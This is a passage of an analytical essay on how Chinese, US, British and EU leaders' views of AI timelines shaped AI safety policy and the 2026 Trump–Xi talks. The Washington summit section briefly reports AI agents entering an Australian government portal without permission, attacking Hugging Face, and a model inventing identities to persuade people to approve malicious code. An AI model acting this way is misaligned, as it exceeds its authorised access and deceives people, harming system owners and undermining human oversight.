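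Wu spoke in Hangzhou ten days after the essay appeared. At the conference, Alibaba announced that its next model was in training and that later ones would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also announced progress on recursive self-improvement. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which reprints the company's release, describes an experiment in which a model called Qwen3.8-Max spent a month designing its own training, checking data and correcting errors. After 33 cycles, its score on a general index of AI ability had risen from 40 to 45.

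Alibaba had surely planned these announcements before Amodei wrote his essay, so they were not a reply to him. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that Wu presents recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, whereas Amodei wanted to slow it. In a 2025 speech, Wu said he was optimistic about living alongside superintelligence and did not ask for any limits.

Scientists gave the most direct reply on 2 December 2026, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao as saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

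Gao and Gong still support some regulation. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao would restrict systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report incidents and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Amodei had also drawn on American aviation regulation in June. Gao and Gong therefore share some of Amodei's fears and remedies, but reject slowing the whole industry.

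Xue raised a serious weakness in Gao's approach while moderating the discussion. Even the developer of a frontier model may be unable to predict when it will exceed its limits. If so, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody can identify them in time. They would need tests during development, a wider margin of safety, or a slower pace until the tests improve.

The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and they supported safety cooperation with the United States, including a system for notifying each other of incidents. The speed of AI was not the main point of disagreement. A scientist can thus accept that AI is accelerating and favour talks while opposing a slowdown.

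### Do short timelines go with support for safety?

None of the six company heads has given a clearly short timeline, so there is little to compare among them. Liang's reasoning comes closest. Like Amodei, he expects AI to speed up its own development, but the two draw very different conclusions. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four-hour meeting. Liang wants to release his most advanced models openly, which would make it impossible to recall one that proved dangerous.

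Liang may have fears about AGI that he would not raise at an investor meeting. Still, his silence about them fits the theory that support for safety cooperation depends more on perceived danger than on when AI is expected to arrive. The scientists who called for licences and large safety budgets in *Science* did not expect AI to arrive any sooner than Liang's range, but they wrote explicitly about catastrophe.

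Zhipu has shown some interest in safety. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about testing and managing dangerous models. Its founder, Tang Jie, has described research on "superalignment", or keeping superintelligence under human direction. Neither fact shows when Zhipu's leaders expect advanced AI, and voluntary commitments constrain a company much less than binding rules.

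### Why company heads rarely ask for a slowdown

If everyone slowed by the same proportion, Chinese companies would stay behind their American rivals, so Chinese company heads have less to gain from a slowdown than Amodei does.

Chip shortages add to this problem. Wu said in September 2026 that worldwide shortages of data-centre equipment were limiting the growth of computing power. A month earlier, a manager at Alibaba had said that hardly any of its AI chips were idle. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its latest AI chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia processors to train GPT-6 Astra. The chips differ, so the numbers are not a direct measure of computing power, but a company this short of chips is already developing AI more slowly than it would like, and its head has little reason to volunteer for a further delay.

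Wu's commercial position is closer to Huang's than to Amodei's. Alibaba makes chips and rents out computing power, and by mid-2026 it had spent 190 billion yuan of a planned 380 billion on AI infrastructure. A general slowdown would leave it with expensive buildings and fewer customers. The pressure on Liang comes from competition. He thinks too many Chinese companies are building models and expects three or four to survive, with prices already low enough for a price war. A company that paused alone might not survive long enough to benefit from pausing.

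Chinese company heads may also worry less about coming second. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, hired from OpenAI, has argued that once someone proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Chan thinks this view is common in China. If it is right, the first company to reach AGI gains a temporary lead rather than lasting control. That weakens the case for a desperate race, but it also removes one reason to negotiate a joint halt.

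State oversight makes it safer for Chinese executives to stay silent. Amodei can criticise his government's chip sales on television and ask Congress for a law, but a Chinese executive who called for a national slowdown would contradict official policy in a country where companies need permission to offer a chatbot to the public. ChinaTalk describes how the previous premier courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, and how Alibaba later suffered in the crackdown on technology firms. Liang may therefore be silent out of caution as well as conviction, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

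The state may also soon own part of DeepSeek. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that a state-backed chip fund was due to join the company's funding round. That investment would give officials another way to influence him and make him more reluctant to enter a public dispute.

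### Do their views reach the leadership?

China's leaders hear from company heads who believe in AGI. In January 2025, Liang attended an official symposium where he could give his opinions on government policy, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. According to ChinaTalk, he met Premier Li Qiang and they supposedly discussed the government's annual work report. Li also invited Yan to a meeting in early 2026, a few weeks after MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong.

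Leaders who meet with company heads are not necessarily persuaded by them. The work report that followed Liang's meeting with Li promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to pursue AGI, he "came out empty-handed". When Liang met Xi a few weeks later, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. These meetings partly served to reassure private business after the crackdown, so an invitation is weak evidence of influence over AI policy.

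Policy on imported chips is a better test of Beijing's beliefs because it forces a choice between supplying AI companies and protecting China's own chipmakers. If Beijing shared Liang's belief in AGI and expected it soon, it would probably have bought as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could. Chan reports that it instead allowed some imports while protecting domestic chipmakers. This policy leaves the companies pursuing AGI with fewer chips, and it fits a long contest for self-reliance much better than a short race to AGI.

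Scientists have more regular access to the leadership than company heads do. Gao lectured to the Politburo at its first AI study session in 2018 and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. His view that development comes first is close to official policy, but he may have his post because he agrees with the leadership, not because he persuaded it. Xue, who is more cautious, has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, so officials have not shut out people who worry about losing control of AI. Neither man's advice to the leadership is public, and committee posts do not show whose arguments convinced Xi.

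## The Trump–Xi AI talks of 2026

In September 2025 the Trump administration told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. In 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. They agreed to a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The administration kept competing with China throughout. Officials explained the talks by citing security threats and misbehaving AI systems, and did not cite a date for AGI.

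### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials in Washington then began considering whether to review new models before release.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order's other main subjects were cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic expanded Glasswing at about the same time, and *The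 Mythos Race* (Lohrmann, 2026) treated the order and the expansion as parts of one story.

The order required nothing of companies. National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks only if companies agreed, and they could not approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Trump asked companies to wait before releasing models, which Biden had not done, though Biden had required them to report their tests. Later that month the government still pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, so it must have relied on some other power, or on pressure.

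Everything in this order makes sense for an official with no opinion about AGI. Mythos could already break into computer systems, and a month's warning would give agencies time to repair their own systems.

### The May summit in Beijing

Trump had visited Beijing in mid-May, about two weeks before signing the order. His officials had done little beforehand to improve relations. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

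Trump and Xi still agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May in reply to a reporter, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop and govern AI. The two governments' last official AI talks, in Geneva two years earlier, had been more about "setting up the table" than producing results, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

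According to The Wire China, American media reported that the summit was planned to cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, though neither government officially confirmed this. None of these problems requires AGI. Talks later in the year broadly followed these topics, as the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents and discussed autonomous weapons in Shenzhen.

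In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, two analysts thought Mythos had helped to put AI safety on the agenda. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that its release had "at least partly" driven the momentum before the summit by turning vague talk about governance into a discussion of cyber vulnerabilities. Her colleague Paul Triolo thought it had made both governments more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

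According to Lee, officials in Beijing at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while China's telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. This gave China a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Lee adds that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to write rules while speeding up deployment. Mythos thus gave China reasons both to cooperate and to compete, whatever its leaders thought about AI timelines.

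The thaw began before Mythos. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, points out in the same collection that the American government had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in February, two months before Mythos, and that the two governments had been calming their trade dispute for half a year. A cordial summit was therefore likely even without the new model, which better explains why the summit included AI risk.

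### The Washington summit

More incidents followed over the summer. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slower pace on 12 September. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to try to persuade them to approve malicious code.

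Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, ChinaTechNews reports. In Ireland that month, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the United Nations, he called the technology "super intelligence".

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was meanwhile preparing an agreement. On the weekend before the summit, he met Chinese officials in New York for trade talks. The two sides discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua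 described the AI exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in a report that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed new limits. Xi said the same day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to the newspaper, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

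The contrast makes Xi look somewhat better than it should. He was speaking as a guest, he had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July, and he offered no limit on Chinese models. Trump was rejecting demands that American executives had made of him that month, a few weeks before an election. But by the end of the visit, both governments had accepted the same two commitments on AI, the dialogue and the channel.

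### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced the results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its English version the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are almost identical except for the name.

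| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list of eight results does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi accepted the term as a courtesy to his host, and his officials saw no need to use it at home.

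Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name "superintelligence dialogue" does not show when he expects superintelligence in the usual sense, or that he thinks it is close enough to need diplomacy. He disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and replaced it, and he has told federal agencies to do the same, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His officials now apply the new name to systems that already exist. His speech at the United Nations should be read with the same caution. The sudden rise in uses of "super intelligence" in official documents in late 2026 also reflects the new vocabulary rather than a change in expectations.

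The difference between "by" and "in" November is probably careless drafting. Neither government named the officials who would take part, said how often they would meet, or listed any topics beyond "risks and benefits", and these omissions matter more than the difference in wording.

### What counts as an incident?

Neither government defined which incidents the channel covers. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

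The summer's two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the entry into the Australian portal, both involved American AI agents and targets that were not Chinese. Washington would have had to report both under a definition that covers any case in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, but neither under one that covers only threats to the other country. The American proposal in New York, which concerned threats to national security, is closer to the narrower definition.

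A channel of this kind has a clear use even if the two governments distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials who traced the intrusion might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning through the channel could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both governments.

But a government that sends a warning also harms itself, because it admits that a company on its territory lost control of a model and reveals something about what the model can do. A government that stays silent is mistaken for an attacker only if the other side traces the intrusion. If that would be ten times as harmful as sending the warning, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of being traced is below 10%. The ratio is only illustrative, but by this reasoning governments would probably report accidents the other side is likely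 to discover and keep quiet about those that stay inside a laboratory. The hidden accidents might be more useful to share, because other developers could learn from them how control fails before anyone is hurt.

Governments can settle definitions later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. If Amodei's September warning about rogue agents is right, AI diplomats may have less than a year. The exchange planned for November comes six months after the May agreement.

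### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

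This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, the principle now extends to every major military operation, and AI is much more likely to play a part in those than in a nuclear launch.

The Shenzhen formula is weaker in another respect. In Lima the two presidents spoke of human control, while Bessent spoke of human involvement. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Bessent moved between "any" military decision and "major" ones within a single sentence, and did not explain which actions are major. He also mentioned "other safeguards". His account is that of one participant, an official who was presenting the agreement on television as an achievement.

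He insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. It does not require either government to build fewer weapons, slow down research or let inspectors in, and each has its own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war. As with the Lima statement, a leader could support it whether they expected AGI next year or never.

### The competition continued

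Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised that the audits would be independent and that they would guard against AI systems gaining access they should not have. Trump said he would create a ten-person board to oversee safety, and supported a rapid expansion of data centres despite objections from nearby communities. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

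The administration published an executive order on super intelligence the same day. Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Because nothing in the accord is binding, it is not safety regulation under the definition used for these cases. It is still more than the administration had asked of the companies a year earlier, and the promise about unintended access looks like a direct response to the summer's incidents.

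Kratsios made clear that the talks with China were not a change of principle. He wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and the United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. His 2025 speech to the Security Council had left room for direct talks between governments, so the dialogue was less of a reversal for him than it might seem.

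The administration also tried harder to keep China from acquiring American AI. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, *The Next Web* reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. Such disputes make technical cooperation on safety harder, because American officials who regard their counterparts as thieves will hesitate to show them how American models work.

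Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring many of those data centres to have a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

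He also said that Chinese companies had ordered very few H200s. In May, Lee had proposed watching those orders to see whether officials who wanted faster AI development or those who feared dependence on America were winning the argument in Beijing. The low orders suggest that those who feared dependence were winning.

### Why the administration changed

The administration began to ask for access to new models before release and to discuss AI risk with China, but it also tightened its chip controls and did not accept binding limits at home. An explanation of the policy change has to account for all of these decisions.

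There is little evidence that officials had shortened their timelines. In the statements described here, Trump, Bessent and Kratsios gave no date for AGI, and Trump ridiculed existential fears the same month he agreed to the dialogue. Officials may have changed their minds in private after Mythos. A shorter timeline would explain the chip rule particularly well, but officials had other reasons for it. They worried about Chinese cyberattacks, and spying allegations involving Nvidia had divided Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how strictly to restrict chips.

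Hacking and visible incidents fit the record much better. Officials began to consider reviewing models after Mythos showed what it could do to software, and the June order was largely about cybersecurity. Bessent sought a channel for incidents after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems. American officials said they wanted alerts from China about threats to national security. Companies were asking for something similar. ABC News reports that in the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The two analysts who credit Mythos did not take part in the talks, but their explanation agrees with the sequence of events and with what the participants said.

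Election pressure probably played a smaller part. Voters had grown hostile to unregulated AI by June, ahead of the 3 November election. The September accord is the step most likely to have been aimed at them, because it let Trump announce safety standards five weeks before the vote without imposing any rules. Yet he used the same occasion to back data centres that local people opposed, which was unlikely to reassure worried voters. The timing of the talks with China fits an electoral motive even less well. Trump agreed to them almost six months before the election and made the Shenzhen agreement two weeks after it.

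Trade bargaining explains where and when the talks took place. Bessent led the economic negotiations and also handled AI. The AI passage is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a loan of two giant pandas. Both leaders wanted a successful visit, and a dialogue is an easy result to announce. But if AI had been a bargaining chip, there should be some sign of what was traded for it. China wanted looser export controls, but the controls got tighter in November. The alert system was hardly a concession to Beijing, since the Americans proposed it.

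Officials probably decided to discuss AI risk with China because of Mythos and the summer's incidents, and used trade diplomacy as an opportunity to do so. New evidence of danger had also led Amodei to ask for slower AI development, but Trump accepted only measures that would not slow it.

The talks are a poor test of the theory that leaders need to trust a rival before they restrain themselves, because neither leader restrained himself. They fit better with Rendall and colleagues' argument that some forms of cooperation need little trust. A government can warn a rival about a runaway AI system, and hope for warnings in return, while doing everything it can to stay ahead.

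### Do the talks matter?

Those who value the talks mostly value the regular contact. The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the AI channel is part of a wider effort to avoid accidental conflict.

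Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the May decision "significant" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been. She is one of the few in this debate to mention the pace of AI, and she uses it as a reason to start with practical cooperation, which she does not think requires the countries to stop competing first.

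Triolo wanted the two governments to go further, and proposed that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for the defensive use of models such as Mythos, so that both countries could repair critical infrastructure. That would address the Chinese fear Lee describes, of being exposed to tools that only Americans have. But it would also give a rival access to some of the most dangerous software in the world, and an administration that accuses Chinese companies of stealing models is unlikely to agree.

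Others doubt that much will follow. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a *Manila Times* report, describes the Washington summit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI important to their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". She had earlier worried about states that can't judge their rivals' abilities. Even a modest exchange of information should therefore have some value, but only if governments use the channel to disclose more than the accidents they cannot hide.

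The sceptics are right that Trump and Xi have agreed to little, and nothing from their three meetings would delay a dangerous model. But Biden's AI dialogue with China lapsed after one meeting, whereas Trump's had continued through three summits by November. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

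## Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union have had to govern AI built mostly by American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it, and Europe's own developers are well behind the leaders. British prime ministers have warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI, yet Britain still has no law on frontier models. The EU does have one, as part of a broader AI law. In 2026 it postponed many of that law's duties, but not those for the most capable models. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the EU's executive, the European Commission, has said when she expected AI to approach human reasoning, which neither Trump nor Xi has done.

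### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. He called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). But The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) reports that he also said humanity could completely lose control of a superintelligent AI, which could lead to extinction. WebJosh's *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety* reports that he described this as an "unlikely but extreme" scenario. He gave no timeline for this scenario.

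Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine the risks on the government's behalf, but did not ask for binding rules. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he said Britain should not be "in a rush to regulate", because it is hard to regulate something one doesn't fully understand and because encouraging innovation had served the country well. The two decisions were consistent, since an institute could provide the understanding needed to write good rules. But without a law, the institute could test a company's models only if the company agreed.

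The summit took place a week later at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that governments should work together to identify the risks. The declaration set no limits on AI and gave no dates. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test models before release.

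### Starmer's government

Keir Starmer's Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That month the new government said it would seek suitable legislation. More than two years later, Britain still relied on existing laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

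Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, put growth first. He told the House of Commons on 13 January 2025 that the government's plan to grow the economy and rebuild public services "shapes our approach to artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also told PoliticsHome that none of the people building frontier models had been able to tell him what their technology would do in three months. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that could soon be out of date, but a weaker reason to delay legislation, because a law takes a year or more to pass and the danger might arrive first.

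In February 2025 the government made two decisions that looked like a retreat from Bletchley. On 11 February it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vance had attacked excessive regulation. A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. On 14 February Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or free speech. *The Guardian* reported later that month that ministers had delayed the promised AI bill to align with the Trump administration.

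The institute changed less than its new name suggests. It dropped some topics but kept working on the most severe dangers, and in November 2026 its directors gave the prime minister a starker warning than Sunak's.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, also described AI as a competition. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), she told a business audience in January that AI was "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and that Britain was in "a race for the future". She was talking about Britain's prosperity and place in the world, not a race to build AGI first.

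### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A spokesperson also said that ministers should not assume existing rules would always be sufficient. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

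On 12 October Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Taken literally, this means superintelligence is arriving now, but *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) does not define the term, and Trump was already using it for AI in general.

He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to build expert institutions. Around the same time, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament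 passes it, ministers could demand some of the access that companies now give voluntarily.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had asked the institute to publish. The institute's two directors wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

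The AI Security Institute did not give a date. Its *Technical primer*, published the same day, said that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
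- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the latest budget for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

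Burnham linked international coordination to the pace of AI more directly than Trump or Xi has. But as in Washington, a visible danger had appeared at the same time. A week earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

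His proposals make it possible to partly separate the two influences. The attack explains the review of every department's defences, but not why he wants to keep people in control of AI that builds other AI. The institute's view of where AI is heading better explains that.

Six days later Reynolds ruled out a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed one, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal requirement (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

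Reynolds did not dispute Burnham's warning, but argued that much of the race is between the United States and China, and that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Britain does lack the authority over every player that the regulator has in Han and colleagues' model. But Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the proposed clause, which would apply to companies anywhere. The two are compatible only if ministers want a reserve power to test models rather than a general duty on every developer.

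### Von der Leyen's forecast

Von der Leyen first mentioned a date at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, when she told heads of state and government that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She adopted the forecast herself on 20 May at the EU's annual budget conference, saying that the Commission had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, published the full passage.

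This is a very short timeline for a loosely defined target. "Approach" could describe almost any distance from human reasoning, and reasoning is only one of the abilities that AGI requires. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, since officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance. She used AI as an example of something nobody could have planned for, and a striking date helped that argument. She did not mention safety rules in the passage.

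The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast. About three months later, the Commission replied that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It named Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award.

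On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called it unscientific and said she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter copied in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also wanted her to seek impartial evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argued that the Commission leaned on the views of American technology executives when making AI policy.

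The scientists had reason to question the sources, since Amodei, Huang and Altman all gain when people expect rapid progress. But their letter names only those three and omits Bengio, who does not run an AI company and has campaigned for strict controls. Von der Leyen's "next year" was also much earlier than the middle of expert opinion. The Commission's earlier estimate of 2050 was close to the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

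Later events have supported the remark more than the letter. OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution of September 2026 is best described as reasoning at or above the level of expert mathematicians. It doesn't show that AI matches people in every kind of reasoning, and the forecast is too vague to score exactly.

### What the AI Act requires, and which duties moved

Nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks. Some of those parts were due to take effect in August 2026, the year von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning.

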